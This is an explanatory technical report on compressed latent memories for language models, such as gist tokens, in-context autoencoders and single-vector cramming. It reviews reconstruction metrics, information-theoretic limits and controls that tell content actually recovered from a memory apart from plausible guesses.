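# Whether language models can report what their compressed latent memory holds

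## What is a compressed latent memory, and what would it mean to report its contents?

A compressed latent memory is a small set of learned vectors (lists of numbers) that stands in for a longer text a language model can no longer see. The text might be a document, an instruction or the record of an earlier conversation. Engineers build such memories mainly to save hardware, because a model that keeps a long text in view must store a lot of data about it while answering. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter model needs 84 gigabytes for this data to answer a single question about a text of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Replacing the text with a few vectors removes most of that storage requirement, but it leaves no record that a person can read. A user who wants to know what the memory contains will most naturally ask the model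 that uses it, and whether the model's answer is reliable is a separate question from whether the memory is useful.

### From tokens to a key-value cache

A language model cuts its input into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and the last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. Within a layer, information moves between positions through attention. From the vector at each position $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the output at that position is a weighted average of the values so far:

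$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The better a query matches an earlier key, the more of that position's value flows in.

Because the attention sum never includes later positions, a token's keys and values stay fixed once the model has computed them. The model stores them in the key-value cache, with one set per layer and position. Later tokens get information from earlier text only through these stored keys and values. The cache is therefore already a latent record of the text, but it is uncompressed and grows with every token.

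### Gist tokens

In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) present the simplest way to shrink that record. Their model receives an instruction and then an input, such as "Translate this to French" and then "The cat". Between them they insert one or more copies of a new token, the gist token, which initially has no meaning. They then change the attention mask, the table that determines which positions each position may attend to. Normally each position may attend to everything before it. Under the changed mask, positions after the gist tokens may still attend to the gist tokens, but not to the instruction. In the formula above, the sum for "The cat" therefore omits the instruction's terms.

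The training is ordinary instruction tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make a good response more probable, and nobody specifies what the gist positions should contain. The word "French" can influence the response only through the gist positions, so weights that carry it into the keys and values there reduce the error. After training, one pass over a new instruction produces its gist, and the instruction's own cache entries can be discarded.

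In this report, the writer is the model or procedure that turns text into compressed vectors (papers call it the encoder or compressor). The reader is the language model that produces text from those vectors (papers call it the decoder). In gisting, one model does both jobs and is trained for both.

This works well for short instructions. With a single gist token, LLaMA-7B did nearly as well as a version without compression. On instructions absent from training, a ChatGPT judge preferred the gist model's response 49.7% of the time, where 50% would be parity. Compression harmed exact wording more than general meaning. Mu and colleagues give an example from a second model, where the instruction listed categories for a news headline, including "Arts & Culture", and the gist model answered "Culture".

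But those instructions averaged only 20 to 26 tokens, which is less than most people would want a memory to hold. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (Petrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method on passages that averaged from 163 to 3,475 tokens and found far more errors. On two of the datasets, gisting performed about as well as a model that saw no passage, even with as many gist tokens as passage tokens, when copying the passage would have been enough. Averaging neighbouring activations, which needs no learned writer, beat gisting on most of the datasets. Masking the text so that the model can only use it through the gist therefore doesn't guarantee that training will teach the model to use the gist well.

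### The main families

A gist enters the reader as cache entries. The other way in is through the reader's input, where a word's vector would normally stand. A soft token is a vector fed in at that point which matches no word in the vocabulary. Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*, give the reason to expect much of such vectors: a soft token can lie between the vectors of many words, and so may represent something more abstract than any one of them. Most of the systems in the literature on latent memory belong to one of these families:

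- Gist tokens store an instruction as cache entries at a few added positions.
- AutoCompressors, the system of Chevalier and colleagues, cut a long document into segments and turn each one into a set of soft tokens (50 in their main experiments) that later segments can attend to.
- In-context autoencoders, which Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, introduced, use a lightly adapted copy of a model to write soft tokens for the unmodified original.
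- 500xCompressor, by Li, Su and Collier (2024), in *500xCompressor*, keeps that arrangement but hands over cache entries instead of soft tokens, and goes down to a single entry for as many as 480 tokens.
- One-vector retrieval memories such as *xRAG* (2024) take the vector by which a search system already indexes a passage and convert it, through a small added network, into one soft token.
- Cartridges have no writer model: an optimisation procedure adjusts a compact key-value cache for one particular document while the reader stays fixed.

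The usual measure for comparing compressed memories is the compression ratio, the number of original tokens divided by the number of vectors that replace them. It is 4 for an in-context autoencoder that packs 512 tokens into 128 vectors, about 40 for an AutoCompressor, and at most 480 for 500xCompressor. These ratios are not directly comparable, because the vectors can differ greatly in size. Mu and colleagues calculate that one position in LLaMA-7B's cache takes 1.05 megabytes (4 bytes × 2 for key and value × 32 layers × 32 attention heads × 128 numbers per head), which is 262,144 numbers. A soft token at the input of the same model has 4,096. The compression ratio therefore doesn't show that a memory made of cache entries can hold up to 64 times as many numbers as one made of the same number of soft tokens.

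### What the training rewards

Suppose a user tells an assistant that her dog's name is Biscuit, that her front door code is 4827, and that she wants replies in Spanish. The system then compresses the conversation into a few vectors and deletes the text. Which of the three facts survive depends a good deal on what the developers trained the writer to do.

One aim is to reproduce the text. The reader receives the compressed vectors $M$ and has to assign high probability to each original token $t_i$ in turn, so the training minimises

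$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log P(t_i \mid M, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}).$$

In-context autoencoders and 500xCompressor both start this way. The loss counts every token equally, whether or not anyone will ask about it, so training encourages the vectors to keep details like the door code. But the reader also gets the preceding tokens, and a word it could predict from those adds almost nothing to the loss. The reader can therefore write out such a word correctly even if the vectors don't hold it.

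AutoCompressors train on a different aim, which is to continue the text: the vectors from earlier segments should make the following segments easier to predict. Here 4827 earns its place only if later text tends to depend on such details. The request for Spanish would do much better, since it bears on nearly every word that follows. Other writers learn from pairs of questions and answers, as in-context autoencoders and 500xCompressor do in a second stage of training, and these keep what the authors of the questions thought worth asking about. (Gisting belongs here too, with instructions and responses in place of questions and answers.)

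The last common aim is imitation. Training compares the reader's probabilities for an answer $y$ to a question $q$ when it has the full text $T$ with its probabilities when it has only the memory, and reduces the divergence between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid T, q)\;\|\;P(y \mid M, q)\big).$$

*xRAG* adds this imitation term to its other objectives, and Cartridges rely on it. Unlike the other objectives, imitation can teach a model to say that something was absent from the session. If the model with the whole session in view would reply that the user never mentioned a cat, a model that imitates it perfectly will give the same reply, provided the training questions include cases like this.

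The choice of training aim has measurable effects. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a Cartridge only to predict the next token of its document, it memorised the document perfectly in 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but did badly on other kinds of question. Ge and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. They had GPT-4 compare responses from an autoencoder pretrained on both reproducing and continuing text with responses from one pretrained only on reproducing it. GPT-4 preferred the first in 36.4% of pairs and the second in 28.5%, and the rest were ties.

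Whatever their aim, writers in all these families compress the input before anyone has asked the question. In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of memory compression, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) trace failures in many kinds of system to methods that irreversibly choose what to keep in advance and so eventually drop something a question needs.

### Why not a text summary?

A written summary has that weakness too. An assistant could end the session by noting "has a dog, gave the door code, prefers Spanish", which leaves out the code's four digits. But the user could read the note, see that the digits were missing, and add them, or delete the whole line if she would rather the assistant did not keep it. Colaco and Lahjouji call learned vectors "opaque (no human can audit it)". A text summary also works with any language model, whereas compressed vectors generally work only with the model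 they were trained for. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) counts summaries and user profiles as memory that lies outside the model's computation until a system retrieves it and puts it back in the prompt. Soft tokens and cache entries are already in the form the model uses to compute.

In return, the vectors can hold more information per token than text. Ge and colleagues compared 128 of their soft tokens with a GPT-4 summary of at most 128 tokens. The judge preferred responses based on the soft tokens in 34.1% of cases and responses based on the summary in 17.6%, with ties in the remaining 48.3%. This advantage is modest given that a soft token can hold far more information than a word and that the autoencoder had trained on examples from the same collection as the test.

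### Four kinds of report

Once the session is compressed and its text is gone, we might ask the reader for several things that are easy to confuse.

One way to report the memory is to recite the conversation word for word. Anyone who kept a copy can score the result by comparing the two texts. Answering a question is a narrower task. "What is my door code?" has one right answer, and the question reveals that the conversation included a door code, so the model reading the memory only has to supply the digits. A request to describe the contents, such as "What do you have from our last conversation?", doesn't reveal what the conversation included. If it included a dog's name, a door code and a language preference, a good description would mention all three. The description doesn't need to repeat any of the original sentences, but it should leave out nothing important and add nothing that wasn't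 there.

A reader should also say when information is missing. If the user asks for her cat's name, the reader should abstain, which means saying that the memory does not contain the answer instead of giving one. The cat's name is missing because the session never mentioned a cat, while the last two digits of the door code might be missing because the compression lost them. A reader with a complete record could recognise the first case by finding nothing about a cat. To recognise the second, it would need some sign that the code once had more digits, and none of the training aims above directly rewards the writer for leaving one.

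Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another, even with the same vectors. In an example from Li and colleagues, the reader recited a mathematical abstract from four compressed entries and wrote "Kato modules" instead of "Kato complexes", but gave the correct word, "complexes", when answering a question about the same passage. A model can also use a memory without reporting its contents. An assistant that replies in Spanish has used the session but reported nothing about it, and the experiments on gist tokens mostly measured this kind of use.

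### Grounded reports and guesses

A report about the memory is grounded if it is correct because of what the memory holds and would change if the memory changed. A guess is a statement that the reader could have produced without the memory, from general knowledge or the wording of the question, and it may well be correct. A model asked for the dog's name might answer "Biscuit" because people give dogs that name, and it could infer from a question written in Spanish that the user would like a Spanish reply. The four-digit door code is much harder to guess, since a blind guess would be right only once in ten thousand tries. To distinguish a grounded answer from a guess, we can replace the memory with one from an otherwise identical session in which the code is 5190. Only a grounded answer would change to 5190.

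Running the reader without any memory shows how far it can get by guessing. Mu and colleagues trained a control model that never received the instruction. On unseen instructions, it scored 31.4 on a measure of word overlap with the reference responses, against 46.6 for the gist model and 48.1 for the model given the full instruction. *xRAG* provides a starker example. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Mistral-7B answered 57.1% correctly with no passage, 65.8% with one compressed vector and 65.9% with the passage itself. The vector nearly matched the passage, but either one raised accuracy by less than nine percentage points over having no passage.

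Abstention needs the same check. A model that replies "I have no record of that" to every question will be correct when the user never mentioned the cat's name, but its reply doesn't depend on the memory. The reply is grounded only if the model would have given a name had the memory come from a session in which the user mentioned one.

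## How much of a text can be recovered from its compressed vectors?

The simplest way to test a compressed memory is to have a model reproduce the text from the vectors alone. Researchers still use the 2023 in-context autoencoder of Ge and colleagues as a baseline for newer systems, and its results show how well this reconstruction can work and how it goes wrong.

### The in-context autoencoder

The system appends $k$ memory tokens, new vocabulary entries with their own learned vectors, to a text of tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_L$. The writer, whose extra trainable weights come to about 1% of the model's size, then processes the whole sequence. Because the memory tokens come last, each can attend to the entire text. The writer's final-layer outputs at the memory tokens' positions, $\tilde m_1, \ldots, \tilde m_k$, are the soft tokens that make up the memory. The paper calls them memory slots. The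 reader takes the slots as input, followed by a special token that signals reconstruction, and generates text.

Pretraining combines the reconstruction loss, here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AE}}$, with a loss of the same form for the next $N$ tokens after the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\log P(w_{L+1}, \ldots, w_{L+N} \mid \tilde m_1, \ldots, \tilde m_k)$$

Training minimises $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{AE}} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$, and values of $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. The reader computes both probabilities, but training changes only the writer's extra weights and the memory tokens' vectors. So the writer has to produce vectors that an unmodified model can use.

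With Llama-7B and 128 slots, reconstruction was almost perfect for texts of up to about 300 tokens. Scores began to fall past 400 tokens. At 500 tokens, the median BLEU score was still above 0.98, but the median exact-match score was only about 0.6. Reconstruction was therefore imperfect at that length despite the high BLEU score, though the exact-match score does not mean that 40% of the text was lost.

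### Why the two scores diverge

BLEU comes from machine translation. It checks how many short word sequences in the output also occur in the original:

$$\text{BLEU} = b \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also appear in the original, and $b$ is a penalty for output that is too short. Exact match, as Ge and colleagues define it, is the length of the correct opening stretch divided by the length of the whole text. If the first 256 of 512 tokens are right and the 257th is wrong, the score is 0.5, whatever follows. (In studies of question answering, the same name means that an answer matches the reference answer exactly.)

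Suppose a 500-word session is reconstructed with one wrong word: the user's door code, 4827, has become 4872. The error changes one word, two word pairs, three triples and four four-word sequences, out of roughly 500 of each, so BLEU is about 0.995. Exact match is 0.9 if the code was the 451st word but 0.02 if it was the 11th.

A median exact match of 0.6 can result from very few errors. If errors fell at random, one wrong token in about 440 would put the first error within the first 300 tokens of half the texts. BLEU better measures how much of the text was recovered, while exact match measures how far one can read before the first error. Neither metric separates harmful errors, such as a wrong digit in a door code, from harmless ones, such as a synonym.

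Reconstruction of the longer texts was much worse with 64 or 32 slots than with 128, and Ge and colleagues concluded that going beyond four tokens per slot was difficult. Stronger models did better at the same ratio. For 512 tokens in 128 slots, BLEU rose from 99.1% with Llama-7B to 99.8% with Llama-2-13B, and the average loss per token fell from 0.017 to 0.004. A loss of 0.017 means that the reader gave each correct token a probability of about 98% on average, but it was shown the correct preceding tokens, whereas in free generation it has to continue from its own mistakes.

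Even though Llama-7B could recite a text almost perfectly from the slots, it predicted the text's continuation less well from them than from the text itself. For a 512-token text, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between) was 9.50 with the slots and 9.01 with the text.

### Errors that read well

Ge and colleagues print one restored text in full, the abstract of a machine-learning paper. The original opens with "Large pretrained language models", and the restoration drops the word "language". It later changes "The results prove" to "The experimental evidence proves". Ge and colleagues compare these errors to the ones people make when they recite from memory, and suggest that the model gives some parts of a text more weight than others.

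The comparison suits those two errors better than some others in the same restoration. In the original, one learning method behaves similarly to another at several levels. In the restored version, the first method "behaves like us to the same extent", which is nonsense, and a new sentence then starts in the middle of the old one. Exact match can also be harsh, since this largely correct text would score close to zero because its first error is at the third word.

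The nonsense is the less worrying kind of error, because anyone reading it would notice. An error like "large pretrained models" is harder to spot because it is grammatical and plausible, and changes the meaning only a little. At each step, a language model has to assign a probability to every possible next token and then produce one. Where the vectors leave a word uncertain, the model reading them fills in a likely one, and nothing in the reconstruction training teaches it to leave a blank. If a session came back as "my door code is 48", the user would see that digits were missing. But if it came back as "my door code is 4872" and the last two digits were wrong, she would have to know the code already to catch the mistake.

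The same thing happens in answers. Ge and colleagues show a passage about a French civil servant who faced up to 30 years in prison for spying. The reader's answer was "up to three years" when the writer had skipped pretraining, but it was correct with the pretrained writer. In a wider comparison, GPT-4 rated the responses based on the pretrained writer as better in 60.4% of cases and those based on the other writer as better in 9.5%. However, the paper supports its claim that pretraining reduces invented content in particular with examples, not a count. The researchers also didn't count restoration errors by type, so their results don't show whether names, numbers or ordinary words are lost first. They did find that restoration collapsed on random text, which bears on how much of the success on ordinary text came from prediction.

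### Dodo and the size of a vector

Qin, Rosset and colleagues (2023), in *DODO*, soon exceeded the four-to-one limit, reporting a BLEU of 98% with 20 tokens per vector, also with LLaMA-7B. In their system, Dodo, a small network scores the tokens of the text, and the system keeps only the model's internal vectors for the highest-scoring ones, without adding memory tokens. The number of vectors it keeps grows with the text, so long texts do not run into a fixed limit of 128. The scoring network learned to give high scores to punctuation marks and conjunctions, which stand where a clause has just ended. Ten types of token made up 95% of the selection.

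Dodo's ratio of twenty to one is not directly comparable with the autoencoder's four to one, because here too the vectors differ in size. Dodo keeps a vector from every layer of the model for each chosen token, while the autoencoder keeps only one vector per slot. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so for a 500-token text Dodo's 25 positions hold about 3.3 million numbers, roughly six times the 0.5 million in the autoencoder's 128 slots. Dodo also adapts the model that reads the vectors, which the autoencoder leaves unchanged. The result still shows that near-complete recitation does not need a position for every four tokens, but it does not show that Dodo packs more text into the same space.

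All these figures date from 2023, and the autoencoder figures are for texts of at most 512 tokens. Researchers have since reached much higher compression ratios and have also asked whether it makes sense to train for recitation.

### Giving up the reconstruction loss

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed reconstruction from training in *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors*. Their system divides a text into stretches and takes the middle token of each as an anchor. It adds a learned vector to mark the anchors, lets every token in the writer attend forwards and backwards, and keeps the anchors' cache entries as the memory. Pretraining uses only the continuation loss, and a second stage trains on questions and answers.

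Using Llama-3.2-1B and compressing 15 tokens into each vector, the system scored 54.95 F1 on datasets of the kind it had trained on from MRQA, a collection of reading-comprehension datasets. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. Adding the reconstruction loss lowered the score to 51.73, and pretraining on reconstruction alone lowered it to 49.93.

The result does not hold consistently across other designs. Liu and colleagues also retrained 500xCompressor with and without the reconstruction loss. Including the loss raised the score from 53.23 to 55.26 at 5 tokens per vector, but lowered it from 44.46 to 43.19 at 51. It made almost no difference on datasets unlike the training data.

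Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a vector that has to store every token uses some of its capacity on tokens nobody will ask about. The second is that the two losses interfere with each other, which they infer from the angle between the losses' gradients being close to 90 degrees for most of the training. I find the first more convincing, because a small step at right angles to a loss's gradient barely changes that loss.

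Whatever the cause, these are gains in answering questions, and a good F1 score does not show that the memory kept the exact wording.

### One vector for 510 tokens

500xCompressor is named for compression ratios near 500 to one. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *FlexComp*, compared it with the in-context autoencoder and the anchor system under equal conditions, retraining each with 34, 10 or 1 vectors for every 510 tokens. The table gives each system's average F1 on the familiar MRQA datasets. The column for 5 tokens per vector comes from Liu and colleagues, who used the same small model and reported an F1 of 71.5 for a version that read the full text.

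| Tokens per vector | 5 | 15 | 51 | 510 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context autoencoder | 47.5 | 44.7 | 41.2 | 36.9 |
| 500xCompressor | 55.3 | 49.1 | 43.1 | 34.6 |
| Semantic anchors | 63.6 | 54.9 | 46.3 | 39.1 |

The autoencoder's average score falls by fewer than eight points when it goes from 34 vectors to one, but this may be because some questions can be answered with little of the text. When Liu and colleagues' anchor system went from 5 to 51 tokens per vector, its score fell only from 70.0 to 65.8 on SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, but from 65.4 to 31.8 on SQuAD, which asks about details of a given paragraph. The SearchQA score therefore probably depends little on the memory. Zhao and colleagues report no run without any memory, so the averages cannot show how much text a single vector preserves.

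These results also don't show the most a vector could hold. Zhao and colleagues trained one model of each design to handle all three memory sizes, choosing the number of vectors at random for each training example. With a single vector, 500xCompressor then scored 38.3 instead of 34.6. The architecture and memory size were the same, so the lower score came from the training.

Zhao and colleagues found that one vector gave a better answer than 34 on about 12% of the questions that a model could answer at least partly with some number of vectors. In one case, the passage gives the name of the actor who played a sitcom character next to the name of the actress who played the character's wife. The model correctly named the actor from one vector but named the actress from 34. Zhao and colleagues think that the larger memory preserves surface details that can mislead the model, while the smaller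 one keeps only the gist. That may be so, but a model could also know the cast of a famous sitcom without any passage, and two imperfect systems will each do better than the other on some questions.

Because texts differ in how many vectors they need, FlexComp also chooses the number for each input. One method starts with a single vector and compresses the text again with more whenever the reader gives its own answer a low probability. This requires the original text, so it can't be used once a session is gone. The other method predicts the number before compression. It stayed within 0.7 F1 points of always using 34 vectors, with average compression ratios between 158 and 236. The autoencoder's average of 158 is the mean of the individual ratios, which is raised by the 27% of inputs that got one vector. Half the inputs got all 34, and the mean was 19.6 vectors, or about one for every 26 tokens.

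### Training at scale

Most of these systems used small models and brief training. Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, trained a writer of 0.6 billion parameters and a reader of 4 billion on nearly 400 billion tokens for each of three compression ratios. The writer averages its outputs over blocks of 4, 8 or 16 neighbouring tokens, depending on the ratio, and a small network converts each average into a soft token. Unlike the autoencoder's reader, this reader is also trained. Versions with a frozen reader did substantially worse in early experiments.

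Li and colleagues first trained the system only to reconstruct texts. It learned to reproduce them with negligible loss but could do nothing else with them. When they trained it only to continue texts, the reader could use the compressed text, but the vectors often lacked details such as exact strings. The paper gives no scores for these trials. The final recipe mixes both tasks, with reconstruction making up about 17% of the pretraining data.

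This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who got better answers without reconstruction, but the two groups tested the memory for different things. Liu and colleagues scored word overlap on reading-comprehension questions, which depends little on verbatim storage. Li and colleagues also used RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that includes finding an exact item hidden in a long text. They suspect that continuation training on a large enough scale might recover the exact details by itself, and they use reconstruction partly to get there faster.

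RULER scores also give some evidence of which details are lost first. Assuming the paper keeps RULER's task numbering, two of the tasks differ only in the hidden item, which is a number in one and a long random identifier in the other. The table shows scores on texts of about 4,000 tokens, alongside scores on LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about clinical documents.

| Tokens per vector | RULER average | Hidden number | Hidden identifier | LongHealth |
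|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 94.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 76.8 |
| 4 | 93.4 | 99.4 | 97.8 | 74.8 |
| 8 | 89.2 | 98.4 | 77.8 | 70.8 |
| 16 | 77.0 | 90.2 | 58.4 | 66.3 |

At four tokens per vector, little is lost on any of these tests. At eight, the reader still finds nearly every number but loses more than a fifth of the identifiers, and at sixteen it loses about two fifths. Long arbitrary strings are therefore lost before short ones. The comparison doesn't show how well names survive, or whether a paraphrase survives better than a number. The ratio alone doesn't explain these losses. KVzip, a method that discards most of the ordinary cache and keeps the remaining entries unaltered, scored 96.0 on the identifiers at the same nominal ratio, although each cache entry holds far more numbers than a soft token.

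Scale has mainly widened the range of texts and tasks that a single system can handle. One system can now compress clinical records, code and arithmetic problems. At a compression ratio of four to one, it stays within about four points of the uncompressed model on RULER, LongHealth and a set of school mathematics problems. Exact recovery is still unreliable at sixteen to one, so Li and colleagues give the model a tool that reopens any compressed segment as ordinary text. This substantially improves the model's search for hidden items, but it works only while the system keeps the original text.

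## How can recovered content be told apart from a good guess?

When a reader reconstructs a session or answers a question about one, it gets some of the correct words from the vectors and others by predicting likely text. BLEU and F1 scores count both.

### Text that nobody could predict

One way to tell recovered content from a good guess is to compress text that the model reading the memory cannot predict. Ge and colleagues did this with their in-context autoencoder, compressing 512 tokens into 128 slots. They made one kind of nonsense by replacing each token of ordinary text with the next entry in the vocabulary, which keeps the pattern of repeated tokens but destroys the meaning. A second kind was completely random tokens.

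| Text | Loss per token | BLEU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Patterned random | 1.63 | 3.5 |
| Completely random | 4.55 | 0.2 |

Ge and colleagues see this as further support for their comparison with human memory, since people also remember meaningful text more easily than nonsense. The table doesn't establish this, nor does it establish the more sceptical reading that almost all of the success on ordinary text was guesswork. The writer was trained on ordinary text, so it may have failed on nonsense for lack of training on it. And a BLEU score near zero doesn't mean that the vectors were empty. On the patterned text, a loss of 1.63 means that the reader, when shown the correct preceding tokens, still gave each correct token a probability of about 20% on average. To find out how much the vectors contributed, we need to know how well the reader would have predicted the same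 text without them.

### One optimised vector per text

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, made that comparison for a memory with no writer model. They placed a single soft token in front of a text and kept the language model frozen. An optimiser then adjusted the numbers in the soft token for up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict each next token of the text. Each text needs its own run, which takes 10 to 20 minutes for the larger models and longer texts. The method is far too slow for everyday use, but it shows how much text one vector can carry when optimisation time is not a constraint.

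There is a limit that no method can exceed. A vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each has at most $2^{db}$ different values, so it can't distinguish more texts than that. With a vocabulary of size $|V|$ there are $|V|^L$ possible texts of $L$ tokens, which gives

$$L \le \frac{d \cdot b}{\log_2 |V|}.$$

A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers has 32,768 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 entries needs up to 16.97 bits, so the vector can hold about 1,931 tokens of an arbitrary sequence, in which any token may follow any other. With a good predictor, ordinary prose needs far fewer bits per token, so the same vector could in principle encode a much longer passage of prose.

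Kuratov and colleagues use three measures. Decoding capacity is the longest text for which the model, given the vector $m$, predicts more than 99% of the tokens correctly:

$$L_{\max} = \max\{L : \text{Acc}(t_1, \ldots, t_L \mid m) > 0.99\}$$

This measure gives the vector credit for words the model would have predicted anyway. Token gain removes them by counting correct predictions with and without the vector:

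$$C_{\text{tokens}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[t_i = \hat t_i(m)\big] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[t_i = \hat t_i\big]$$

Here $\hat t_i$ is the model's most probable token after the true tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}$, and $\hat t_i(m)$ is its most probable token when the vector is placed before those tokens. A token that the model predicts correctly both with and without the vector cancels out.

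Token gain treats all remaining words alike, although some were nearly predictable and others were complete surprises. Information gain takes the degree of surprise into account. It is the number of bits of uncertainty about the text that the vector removes:

$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM}+m}, \qquad H_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

$H_{\text{LM}+m}$ is the same sum with $m$ added to the conditions. A memory that fully preserves a four-digit door code supplies 13.3 bits if all 10,000 codes were equally likely beforehand. If the reader would have guessed "Biscuit" as a dog's name with a probability of one in fifty (an invented figure), preserving the name supplies 5.6 bits. If a question written in Spanish already made the user's preference for Spanish replies 90% likely, storing that preference would add only 0.15 bits.

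### The same number of bits for different texts

Kuratov and colleagues tested three sources of text. The first was a collection of old books that the models had probably seen in training. To rule out memorised text, they also used fan fiction published after October 2024, when the models were already out. The third source was random sequences of words from a list of 100,000. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with one vector:

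| Text | Longest text (tokens) | Token gain | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The scores for books and new fan fiction are almost the same, so familiarity with the books doesn't explain the result. With random words, the longest text is half as long, but the information gain falls by just 7%. The vector supplies roughly the same number of bits each time, and those bits cover more tokens when the model can predict part of the text itself. Plots of individual texts show the same pattern. If a text's total uncertainty is below a certain limit, which differs between models, the vector removes all of it. For harder texts, it removes about the same fixed amount.

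This near-equality holds for the Llama models, but Pythia, OPT and Mamba models gained between a quarter and a half more bits on random words than on books. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that the random-word lengths may also be slightly overstated, because the tokeniser splits many dictionary words into several tokens. Once the model has the first token of such a word, the rest are easier to predict.

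The length of the longest text and the token gain on books do not refer to the same texts, so the difference between them, 474 of 1,568 tokens, is not the number of tokens the model guessed. For the smallest Mamba model, the longest text is 32 tokens and the average token gain is 65.5, which would be impossible if the gain came from texts of 32 tokens. The average must include longer texts that the vector preserved only in part. To find the number of guessed tokens, we would have to count the correct predictions with and without the vector on the same text.

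By a rough estimate of information gain, the autoencoder's memory slots held more information about random text, which it could not reproduce, than about ordinary text, which it reproduced almost perfectly. If Ge and colleagues drew their random tokens evenly from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000, no predictor without the memory could average a loss below $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$. With the slots, the loss was 4.55, so the slots removed at least 5.8 units of loss per token, or 8.4 bits, which comes to about 4,300 bits for the whole text. Llama-7B's perplexity on ordinary text was about 9, which corresponds to a loss of 2.2, so there the slots had to supply only around 1,600 bits, or somewhat more because the opening of a text is harder to predict.

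### Limits of the optimised vectors

A vector that encodes 1,568 tokens exists, but that doesn't mean a compressor could produce it. The optimiser can test its vector against the frozen model thousands of times, while a compressor normally has to produce one after reading the text once. Kuratov and colleagues also found that runs from different starting points gave very different vectors for the same text, and that blends of two successful vectors produced errors. A compressor therefore can't rely on similar texts having similar vectors, which may be part of why producing them is difficult.

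The vector for Llama-3.1-8B also takes up slightly more disk space than the plain text it replaces. It has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, and its information gain of 4,866 bits is only about 7% of that.

The accuracy measure is also limited because, like the autoencoder's loss, it relies on the true preceding words, which a user asking for her old session can't supply. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and then let the models generate freely. With Llama-3.1-8B and 1,568 tokens, average accuracy was 99.96% with the true words supplied and 40% without them. In another set of runs with the same model and length, it fell from 99.7% to 1.3%. The standard deviation around the 40% was 49 percentage points, so most texts probably came out either almost complete or almost entirely wrong, and the average over a small set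 could vary widely. The errors clustered at the first two tokens, and when the model starts with the wrong word, it no longer reproduces the rest of the stored text.

Tarasov and colleagues solved this by adding the text one token at a time and moving on only when the model predicted everything so far correctly. One vector then held 1,438 tokens on average, and the model recited them without help. *Memory Tokens* (2025) had already shown unaided recitation for shorter texts. It used the same basic procedure, training only the vector of a new vocabulary entry, but continued until the model generated the text exactly or ran out of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B restored all 20 texts in each test set, including texts newer than its training data. These vectors worked only for recitation, so perfect recall from one of them is little evidence of whether the model could answer a question from it.

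With the step-by-step method, Tarasov and colleagues also compared the number of optimisation steps each added token took with how surprising the token was to the model without the vector. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.59 for four models, and it was positive in every text. Predictable words took almost no steps to store. How much text a vector can hold also depends on the model that reads it. Qwen3-8B could reproduce 774 tokens from one vector, but only 119 after the researchers cut the model down to its first layer and briefly retrained it.

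### Facts that contradict expectation

Random words are hard to guess, but few people will ask an assistant to remember them. Another test uses ordinary sentences in which the likely guess is wrong. *When Less is More* (2026) compresses passages that contradict well-known facts, for example by placing Einstein's birth in France, then tests recall of the altered fact with a multiple-choice question that includes plausible alternatives. A model relying on general knowledge would choose Germany, so choosing France is good evidence that the altered fact survived compression.

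The test used writers of several sizes with the same 8-billion-parameter reader. At 16 tokens per vector, a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA writer scored 0.81 on BLEU and answered 82% of these questions correctly. A 90-billion-parameter writer scored higher on BLEU, at 0.86, but answered only 65% correctly. *When Less is More* attributes this to larger writers replacing source facts with prior knowledge, as when "the white strawberry" comes back as "the red strawberry". One such substitution hardly affects BLEU. The accuracy figures don't prove this explanation, because they don't separate answers that revert to common knowledge from answers that are wrong for other reasons. But they do show that a writer can score higher on BLEU while preserving fewer of the facts the questions test.

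An altered fact is a harder test than a door code. The reader may receive "France" from the memory and still answer "Germany" because that fits everything else the model has learned. With a door code, the memory has no strong expectation to overcome.

### Controls for a report

To test a report about a past session, we can ask the model each question with that session's memory, with no memory, and with another session's memory. We keep the wording and model settings the same each time.

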